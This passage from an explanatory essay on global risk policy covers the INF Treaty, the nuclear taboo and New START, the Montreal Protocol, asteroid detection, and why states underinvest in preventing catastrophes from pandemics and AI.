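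Governments drew different conclusions from the research on nuclear winter. In 1985 the US Defense Department accepted that nuclear winter was possible and argued that this strengthened the case for its existing policy, including missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that the research by American and Russian scientists had been a great stimulus to act, though he said this long after the event, when he risked nothing by saying it.

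About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, when it aired on 20 November 1983. Researchers who surveyed people before and after it found little change in their views on arms policy, perhaps because most viewers already feared nuclear war. Reagan, who had seen it the month before, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. His reaction shows why a frightening film doesn't reliably build support for disarmament, since the same fear can justify more weapons.

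### From the streets of Bonn to the treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty grew out of a dispute over missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, while offering talks to limit both sides' weapons.

In the protests that followed, about a quarter of a million people marched in Bonn, then the West German capital, in October 1981. The next month Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs, an idea that West German Social Democrats had already discussed. Some of Reagan's advisers liked this "zero option" because they expected the Soviets to refuse, and at first they did. In October 1983 some three million people demonstrated across Western Europe, but the American missiles began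 to arrive in November, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

Gorbachev took office in March 1985. That November he and Reagan declared in Geneva that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits this declaration with helping to create the conditions for later treaties. At Reykjavik in October 1986 the two leaders discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defence. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that the US limit missile defence before any deal on the missiles in Europe, and he and Reagan signed a treaty on those missiles that December.

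The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty covered only a few percent of their warheads, but for those missiles it went further than the proposed freeze, which would have left them in place.

### Who deserves the credit?

Wittner gives the movement a large share of the credit, as does the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998). Knopf's claim is more limited, covering only why American governments sought arms talks in the first place. He finds that protest worked in three ways: it threatened leaders with losing votes, gave members of Congress a reason to withhold money for weapons, and supplied ideas that sympathetic officials could use.

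| Main cause of the 1987 treaty | Who argues for it | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peace movement | Wittner; Knopf, for the decision to negotiate | Reagan made his first offers when protest was growing | Protest had shrunk by 1987, and the missiles had arrived despite it |
| Gorbachev | Archie Brown | Soviet policy changed soon after he took office | The zero option was already on the table |
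| Soviet economic weakness | Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth | Gorbachev told colleagues in 1986 that an arms race was beyond the country's strength | The economy had stagnated for years without such concessions |
| Reagan's build-up | Peter Schweizer | NATO had missiles to trade away | The first Soviet response was to leave the talks |

Private records are the most useful evidence for distinguishing between these explanations, because leaders have reasons to flatter protesters in public. Reagan's former national security adviser Robert McFarlane later said the administration saw the freeze as a serious threat to its weapons programme in Congress and to Reagan's re-election. This supports Knopf's account of why the administration wanted to be seen negotiating, but it doesn't show that the administration wanted an agreement.

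The Soviet leaders Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko faced much the same economy and American build-up as Gorbachev, but only Gorbachev accepted the zero option. Economic weakness and American pressure may have made a change of policy attractive, but they can't explain its timing without the change of leader. Minutes showing that Andropov was preparing similar concessions before he died would weaken the case for Gorbachev's importance.

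The movement may also have influenced Gorbachev. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced contacts between Western scientists and Soviet advisers such as the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who pressed for restraint on testing and missile defence. If records showed that these advisers changed Gorbachev's decisions, the movement would deserve some credit for his concessions, even though it had lost its votes in Washington.

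The argument that the Western arms build-up led to the INF Treaty counts most strongly against the European protesters. Had they stopped the deployment of American missiles in 1983, the Soviets would have had less reason to give up their SS-20s. But without the protests, Reagan might never have offered to abolish the whole class of missile. The evidence best supports the view that protest affected what Washington proposed, and that the treaty came about because Gorbachev was willing to accept it.

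### Is there a taboo against using nuclear weapons?

The movement may also have had the less visible effect of making nuclear weapons harder for governments to use. No government has used one in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains why the superpowers did not attack each other, but it doesn't explain as well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, as in Vietnam.

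In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a norm against first use developed after Hiroshima, partly because of the anti-nuclear movement, and that it restrained American leaders in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. Her evidence includes statements by officials who resented the norm, such as Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who complained privately in 1953 that a taboo surrounded atomic weapons and said the government should try to destroy it. Sceptics reply that leaders may instead have lacked suitable targets, feared a Soviet response, or not wanted to set a precedent for others.

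*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested whether the American public shares the taboo. Respondents read a news story about a terrorist group building a nuclear weapon in a remote part of Syria. The United States could try to destroy the weapon with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the story gave the same number of civilian deaths for both options. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were 90% likely to succeed, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance.

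Sagan and Valentino then tested a much bloodier scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents imagined a war in which invading Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers, while a nuclear strike on an Iranian city might end the war instead. About 56% preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48% preferred it when it would kill two million.

These results are strong evidence against most Americans holding an absolute taboo on using nuclear weapons, because such a taboo would not weaken when the weapon became more useful. Still, four fifths of respondents chose the conventional strike when it worked equally well. The experiments are weaker evidence about leaders, who would have to give the order and live with the consequences. People answering an online survey may also give little thought to what they are approving. Tannenwald's theory could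 still be right if the norm binds officials more than voters, but public outrage could not be relied on to stop a president who wanted to break it.

### The ban treaty and the end of New START

The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from a peak of around 70,000 warheads in 1986 to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a release by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Of these, about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and more than 2,000 were on high alert.

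The decline in total warheads may be ending. It has recently depended on Russia and the United States dismantling retired warheads faster than states deploy new ones. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda's (2026) estimate of the usable stockpile is about 130 warheads higher than their estimate for a year earlier. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal fastest.

Campaigners have meanwhile won the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since January 2021. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty. By the first review conference, in late 2026, 75 countries had joined and another 26 had signed (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, 2026). The nine nuclear-armed states did not attend the conference.

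The treaty's membership has therefore passed one third of states, the point at which norms often begin to spread quickly, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The campaign's Melissa Parke still pointed to Britain's new inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expanded compensation for victims as signs of influence. Helping victims is much easier for a nuclear power than disarming, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the conference caused either step. The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to help people harmed by testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

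New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with inspections to verify compliance. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, and in 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired. President Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

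The American government's reason was that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense while China was building up its arsenal. China replies that its arsenal is far smaller than America's or Russia's. Russia has argued that any wider treaty should include Britain and France.

Within days, the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). The Air Force said it could add warheads to its land-based missiles if ordered to, il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* reported. Russian and American negotiators had agreed in February that talks should start soon. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that they should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

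On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan had used those words in a radio address in April 1982, then told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you!" The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. Reagan and Gorbachev adopted the statement in 1985, and a treaty with inspections followed within about two years. Russia and four other nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

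## When have states acted on a global danger with little public pressure?

Governments protected the ozone layer and set up a search for dangerous asteroids without protests on the scale of those against nuclear weapons. Scientists identified both dangers, officials wrote the policies, and the largest producer of ozone-destroying chemicals eventually backed a treaty to limit them. Protection also cost so little that the United States stood to gain even by acting alone. Millions of people have marched over climate change, yet global emissions have kept rising.

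### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, were destroying it. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards unchanged until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom survives its reactions with ozone, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1971 scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer and estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

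American consumers reacted before their government did. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that they soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, at a time when the United States used almost half the world's CFCs. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. Giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice, and the danger of skin cancer was easy to picture.

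The boycott had much less effect on refrigerators and air conditioners, which had no ready alternative. There was also little similar pressure in Europe, where the public was mostly indifferent and producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries persuaded governments to resist limits. But the boycott helped indirectly, because American firms that had lost most of their spray-can market had less to lose from an international limit and more reason to look for substitutes. Consumer pressure therefore mattered most about ten years before the treaty, and in only one of the countries that negotiated it.

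The first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed governments to do research and share data but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. This "hole" alarmed officials and gave newspapers an image they could publish. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

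The evidence was weaker then than people now tend to remember. A panel set up by NASA did not confirm until 1988 that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, so the negotiators had acted on a well-supported theory about a very serious harm.

### Why the United States wanted a treaty

American officials disagreed about the treaty until a few months before they signed it. The White House budget office was sceptical of strict controls, and the EPA favoured them. Sunstein reports that a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the argument. It found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, by either the industry's estimate or the EPA's. Both the Council and the EPA expected more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nothing was done.

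The EPA valued the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and its cost at about $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. If only the United States made the cuts, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion, or about $65 for every dollar spent.

Most of the deaths in this calculation were generations away, so the result depended heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future benefits. A benefit of $100 in a century is worth about $14 today at a rate of 2%, but only 12 cents at 7%. The officials used a relatively low rate. Sunstein thinks this may show some altruism towards future generations, though only towards future Americans. This is a rare case of a government giving substantial weight to people born a century later in a decision about an industry.

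### How the treaty drew countries in and kept them there

Once some countries limit a chemical, others can profit by making more of it. DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest producer of CFCs, warned that manufacturers might move to countries outside the agreement. To discourage this, the treaty required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect, and later to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and its losses would grow as more countries joined. South Korea, whose manufacturers depended on exports, joined in 1992.

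Trade restrictions alone would have been harsh on poorer countries, which had done little to cause the damage. The treaty gave them ten extra years to meet each limit, but China and India still refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

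The Montreal Protocol's first target, halving CFC use, would not have saved the ozone layer, so the procedure for revising the treaty mattered more. Expert panels report on the science and the available technology at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a vote that binds them all, without needing approval from each national parliament. In 1990 they agreed that developed countries would end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because each country has to ratify the change.

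The CFC cuts were possible because industry found substitutes. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, but resumed as a treaty became more likely. In 1986 it endorsed international limits. Sunstein finds its reasons unclear, but CFCs were not especially profitable, and American companies probably expected to profit from selling the substitutes. Some European officials suspected that the American companies had already developed substitutes in secret.

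One group of the first substitutes still damaged ozone somewhat, and another, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), warms the climate but does not damage ozone. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members also agreed to reduce HFC use, with a target of an 80% cut by 2047 according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

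The treaty has ended about 99% of the use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and every country has joined. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the official scientific assessment of 2022, which expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a more recent estimate that the Antarctic hole will recover by the 2070s.

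The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, attributes this mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. At its largest, the hole measured 10.5 million square miles. A scientist who has long led NASA's ozone research estimates that it would have been one or two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

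The treaty also has weaknesses that few people outside the field know about. It exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. In 2018, scientists discovered that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and air measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The emissions fell after China tightened enforcement. Such discoveries depend on measuring stations, and *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the capacity to track recovery is disappearing.

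Funding is falling too. The treaty's technical panel estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Members had provided a record $965 million for the previous three years. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that they agreed on $695 million in November 2026. That is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. The treaty never needed a mass movement and has none to defend its budget, though most of the danger to the ozone layer has passed and much of the remaining work concerns the climate.

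### Why one country could search for asteroids

An asteroid ten kilometres across probably killed off the dinosaurs (apart from birds) 66 million years ago. Scientists proposed this explanation only in 1980, and over the next decade a few astronomers began asking for a systematic search for dangerous asteroids. The US Congress took an interest in the early 1990s, and its interest grew in 1994, when fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth.

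| Mandate or goal | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's 1998 goal, at the urging of Congress | Find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across within ten years | NASA reached the target a few years late, and astronomers now know of about 95% |
| Act of Congress, 2005 | Find 90% of those at least 140 m across by 2020 | Astronomers have found a little under half of an estimated 25,000 |

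The first search greatly lowered the estimated risk to humanity by finding asteroids, without deflecting any. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. He puts it at only 1 in 120,000 for the next hundred years, because astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and none of those is on course to hit.

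The second mandate shows the weakness of policy that nobody campaigns for. Congress set the 2005 target but for several years provided only about $4 million a year for the work, and NASA's specialised space telescope will not launch before late 2027. Although 60% of Americans said in a 2023 Pew Research Center poll that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for returning astronauts to the Moon, hardly any seem to have complained when the deadline passed.

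Even so, the United States has done most of the searching and found the great majority of known near-Earth asteroids. A telescope in Hawaii or Chile protects Brazil as well as it protects the United States, and one good catalogue is enough for everybody. NASA's spending on planetary defence has since risen to a few hundred million dollars a year, less than 0.01% of the federal budget. No industry profits from asteroids, so no company lobbied against looking for them. (Economists distinguish public goods that one country can supply from those that need everyone's help.)

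### Pushing an asteroid, and the warning of 2025

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that circles a larger one. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set the threshold for success at 73 seconds. The recoil from debris flying off the surface added to the push, so Dimorphos gained about 3.6 times the momentum that the spacecraft alone would have given it.

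The test changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. Over ten years, this adds up to about 850 kilometres, and orbital motion can roughly triple that distance. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so to be sure that a threatening asteroid of this size would miss, engineers would need a larger push, several spacecraft or decades of warning from early detection.

Soon afterwards, in December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that could destroy a city. By late January 2025, astronomers warned of a more than 1% chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032. On 18 February NASA's estimate reached 3.1%, the highest on record for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week the estimate had fallen close to zero.

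In a false alarm, the estimated chance of impact can be expected to rise and then collapse. If an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 1.2 million kilometres long, and the Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, lies on that line, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Further observations usually shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it.

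Astronomers had agreed in advance that a 1% chance of impact would trigger a notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network, a UN-endorsed group of observatories. Nobody had to decide during a scare whether to raise the alarm. The network published its notice, space agencies began to consider their options, and observatories shared measurements until the danger disappeared.

Deflecting the asteroid 2024 YR4 would have been harder politically than finding it. The possible points of impact stretched from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. Too weak a push could have moved the impact from one country to another, so even the one country able to attempt a deflection would have needed the consent of others.

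### The contrast with climate change

In September 2019, organisers of a week of climate protests counted more than six million participants worldwide. There was never a comparable movement to protect the ozone layer. In the survey of 125 countries by Andre and colleagues, 89% of people wanted their government to do more about climate change. Yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025.

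Sunstein explains the difference by comparing the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. In a prominent study, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Kyoto set no limits for developing countries, including China and India, whose emissions were growing fastest. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 earlier that year against any treaty that exempted them, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Companies that had supported the Montreal Protocol also opposed Kyoto.

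Sunstein argues that American officials of both parties believed Kyoto was a bad deal for their country and acted on that belief. He does not claim that the Kyoto estimates were right, and some economists thought they understated the benefits. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, replies that the comparison plays down large differences between the two problems and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. Fossil fuels certainly matter far more to a modern economy than spray cans do.

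The Kigali Amendment is a fairer test because it limits gases that warm the climate. KT Press reports that full compliance could prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from American manufacturers that had replacements ready to sell. The Senate had earlier voted unanimously against a treaty like Kyoto, but it accepted a climate measure when the measure was cheap and domestic industry stood to gain. This supports Sunstein's explanation, even if one doubts his figures.

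Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. The United States left the agreement in January 2026 and sent no delegation to that November's UN climate summit in Turkey, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. The summit ended without its usual political decision for the first time since 2009. Business Standard's *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks* reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels, while India and China were willing to accept it. According to the rejected text, the world would still warm by about 2.6 °C if countries carried out their current plans in full.

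This is an improvement on the 3 to 3.5 °C the UN expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Much of the progress has come from cheap solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which make it profitable to replace fossil fuels, just as new chemicals made it profitable to replace CFCs. Public pressure probably helped too, because governments subsidised these technologies for years while they were expensive.

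### Would the same conditions hold for pandemics and AI?

Four conditions help explain why ozone and asteroid policy worked: protection cost little, the science was reasonably clear, few producers needed regulating, and the leading state would benefit even if it acted alone. These conditions are inferred in hindsight from two successes, so they are better treated as a checklist than as a general rule.

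| | Low cost | Clear science | Few producers | Leading state gains by acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | No industry to regulate | Yes |
| Climate change | No, though costs are falling | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Engineered pandemics | For some measures | Partly | For some tools | For many measures |
| Advanced AI | Not for strict limits | No | Yes, for now | Disputed |

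Climate science is at least as solid as ozone science was in 1987, so clear evidence is apparently not enough to make states act as they did on ozone. It may matter less than the other conditions.

For engineered pandemics, the closest match to the ozone case is the business of making DNA to order. A fairly small number of companies make most of it, and they can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. Governments could copy the Montreal trade rules by denying research funding to laboratories that buy from companies that don't check. This may not work for long, because machines that let laboratories make their own DNA are improving.

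Preparedness in general should also be in America's interest. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. If a pandemic that costly has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $320 billion. The five-year preparedness plan that Congress declined to fund would have cost about $18 billion a year, so it would have paid for itself if it reduced that loss by 6%.

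Congress's refusal to fund pandemic preparedness is hard to explain if states simply do what benefits them. Companies bore most of the cost of the CFC controls, and the largest expected to sell the replacements. Pandemic preparedness needs taxpayers' money every year, and the companies that would gain from it, such as makers of vaccines and air filters, have other products to sell. Policy made with little public pressure seems to work best when an organised group profits from it, or when it costs as little as NASA's asteroid work did.

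Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, and they rely on specialised chips from even fewer manufacturers. The CFC industry was similarly concentrated, and members of an AI agreement could restrict chip sales to countries that refuse to join. But once a developer publishes an AI model, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, so the number of people who could misuse it may grow quickly.

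The other conditions look worse for AI. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas AI is almost the entire business of some leading developers, and governments also want it for their armed forces. Experts disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, and nobody has found an equivalent of the ozone hole, a measurement that both sides accept as evidence of the danger. If Ord's estimate of one in ten is roughly right, the United States would gain enormously from making its own companies' systems safe, even if no other country did. Officials who think the risk is negligible, or who fear that China would take the lead, will see only drawbacks in doing so.

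The most promising lesson from ozone is probably that good substitutes make an agreement easier to reach. Methods that made AI systems much safer with little loss of performance would do the same, and companies that were good at them might support rules that forced competitors to catch up. DuPont resumed its search for substitutes once it expected regulation, so governments may have to make strict rules look likely before safer methods are ready.

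## Why do national interests lead states to do too little?

Safety from existential risk is a global public good, a benefit that reaches every country whether or not it helped to pay. If one country finds a way to stop engineered viruses from spreading, people everywhere become safer, and protecting one country leaves no less protection for the others. Each government is therefore tempted to free ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. Free riding helps explain why states avoid very expensive measures and why they race each other to build dangerous technologies. It doesn't explain why they neglect cheap measures that would be worth the cost to a country even if no other country contributed.

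### What a government leaves out of its sums

Suppose a measure would save a million lives worldwide in expectation. If each life is worth $10 million, the measure is worth $10 trillion to the world. A country with 4% of the world's people that counts only its own losses would value it at $400 billion, only a twenty-fifth of its value to the world. If the measure cost $1 trillion, that country would not pay for it, even though the benefit to the world would be ten times the cost.

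Toby Ord gave Wiblin a similar figure for the United States. He put its share of the world's population at about 5%, so he would expect its government to underweight these risks by a factor of about 20. A country that wants to survive can still ignore the 95% of the harm that falls outside its borders, which answers Wiblin's suggestion that the problem might not be neglected because nobody wants to die and no country wants to disappear.

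Counting future people widens the gap between the total benefit of preventing extinction and the share that states capture. Bostrom points out that even a world state might capture only a small fraction of that benefit, the part that goes to people already alive. On his conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the eight billion people alive today are fewer than one in a million of those with something to lose. He notes that future people would gladly pay the present generation to protect them but have no way to do so. Readers who give no weight to people who may never exist will find the gap much smaller.

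Free riders are also hard to punish. A government can answer a foreign tariff with a tariff of its own, which mainly hurts the offender. If it answers another country's carbon emissions by emitting more, it harms everyone, including itself. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* names the lack of sanctions as one obstacle to climate agreements, alongside people's misjudgement of the risk. (The Montreal Protocol got round this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.)

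But free riding explains neglect only when a measure costs more than it is worth to any single country. If the measure in the example cost $100 billion, the country would come out $300 billion ahead even after paying the whole bill, and every other country would be protected for free.

### Prevention can pay for one country alone

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it cares only about Americans. Their argument uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life in expectation. American agencies use values close to this when they assess rules on road safety or pollution.

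Now suppose that a set of measures lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill every American by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand:

340 million people × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

The measures would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, so even a purely selfish country should be willing to pay up to $3.4 trillion for them. Shulman and Thornley are more careful in their own calculations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, from a world population of less than nine billion, and they discount later benefits.

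| | Simple sum | Cautious version | Less cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 340 million | 330 million | 330 million |
| Each one's chance of dying in the catastrophe | 100% | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Cut in the risk, in percentage points | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discounting over ten years | None | 7% a year | 3% a year |
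| Benefit to the United States | $3.4 trillion | $646 billion | About $8 trillion |

The measures are expected to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and include protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new viruses, and research on AI safety. Even the cautious version passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people who are already alive. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, agree that many measures of this kind probably pass such a test.

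The weakest number is the estimated cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates, which imply at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war over the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade. To achieve the 0.1-point cut, the measures would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk per decade. On the cautious assumptions, they would need to cut it by only about 0.06 points to break even. But if Ord's estimates are ten times too high, breaking even would mean removing a third of the whole risk, which is much harder to believe.

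Another cost estimate gives a similar result. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a conservative estimate that spending $250 billion would reduce existential risk from pandemics by 1%. With Ord's 3% risk this century and eight billion people, that comes to about $104,000 per life saved. If the United States paid the full cost and counted only its own citizens, the cost would be about $2.5 million per life saved, roughly 24 times as much but still well below $10 million.

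A country's self-interest doesn't justify paying for every useful measure. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States. If the European Union's 450 million people valued their safety as highly as Americans do, it would be worth about $880 billion to them. Both could gain by sharing the cost, but neither would gain by paying alone. Free riding is a serious obstacle to measures like this.

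Their sum also leaves out the profits or military advantage a country would lose by delaying a powerful AI system. About $300 billion of the $320 billion they itemise would go on pandemics and biological weapons. AI would get up to $10 billion, for research and for work on rules and institutions, although it makes up more than half of the risk they count.

This omission matters for another of their claims, that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave future people overwhelming weight. They argue that cost-benefit analysis already justifies the best measures, and that each further measure reduces risk by less. Suppose engineered pathogens have a 10% chance of causing a serious outbreak, which then has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving one of these chances reduces the total risk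 by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point. The argument is reasonable for pandemics, but less convincing for AI if only a long and costly delay would reduce the danger much.

Governments can also count what their citizens would pay out of moral concern. The US Justice Department once considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

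### Short terms, disbelief and lobbying

Free riding between states may explain why small countries don't pay to prevent catastrophes, but something else must be holding back a large country that would profit from paying alone. Ord, for example, recommends a budget of $80 million a year for the Biological Weapons Convention, and no large country offers the money. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the United States would profit from paying all of it for a decade if that cut the chance of a global catastrophe by just one in 800,000.

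States do too little partly because terms of office are short. At 1.85% per decade, the chance of a global catastrophe during a four-year term is about 0.7%. A president who spends nothing on prevention therefore has a more than 99% chance of leaving office without a catastrophe, and one who spends a great deal will have few visible results. Ord told Wiblin that British officials thought the subject was serious and wanted more time for it, but had to return to reports their ministers needed within days.

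Governments do pay for some projects that take decades. The United States orders submarines that enter service long after the president who approved them has left office, and the contracts create jobs straight away. Short terms of office seem to do the most harm when a project benefits nobody in its early years.

Citizens free ride on prevention, as states do. Shulman and Thornley observe that many people would benefit from a safer world but few have a personal interest in working for one, because a campaigner bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. On their cautious figures, the measures are worth about $2,000 to each American, and few people would give up a career to lobby for that.

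Disbelief in the risk may matter more than either. An official who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller than Shulman and Thornley do would value the same measures at about $6 billion and, on that estimate, would be right to refuse to spend $400 billion on them. Ignoring foreigners reduces the value only 25-fold. Officials rarely have to defend such a low estimate of the risk with numbers. American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, but that requirement can't make Congress fund a programme whose benefits exceed its costs.

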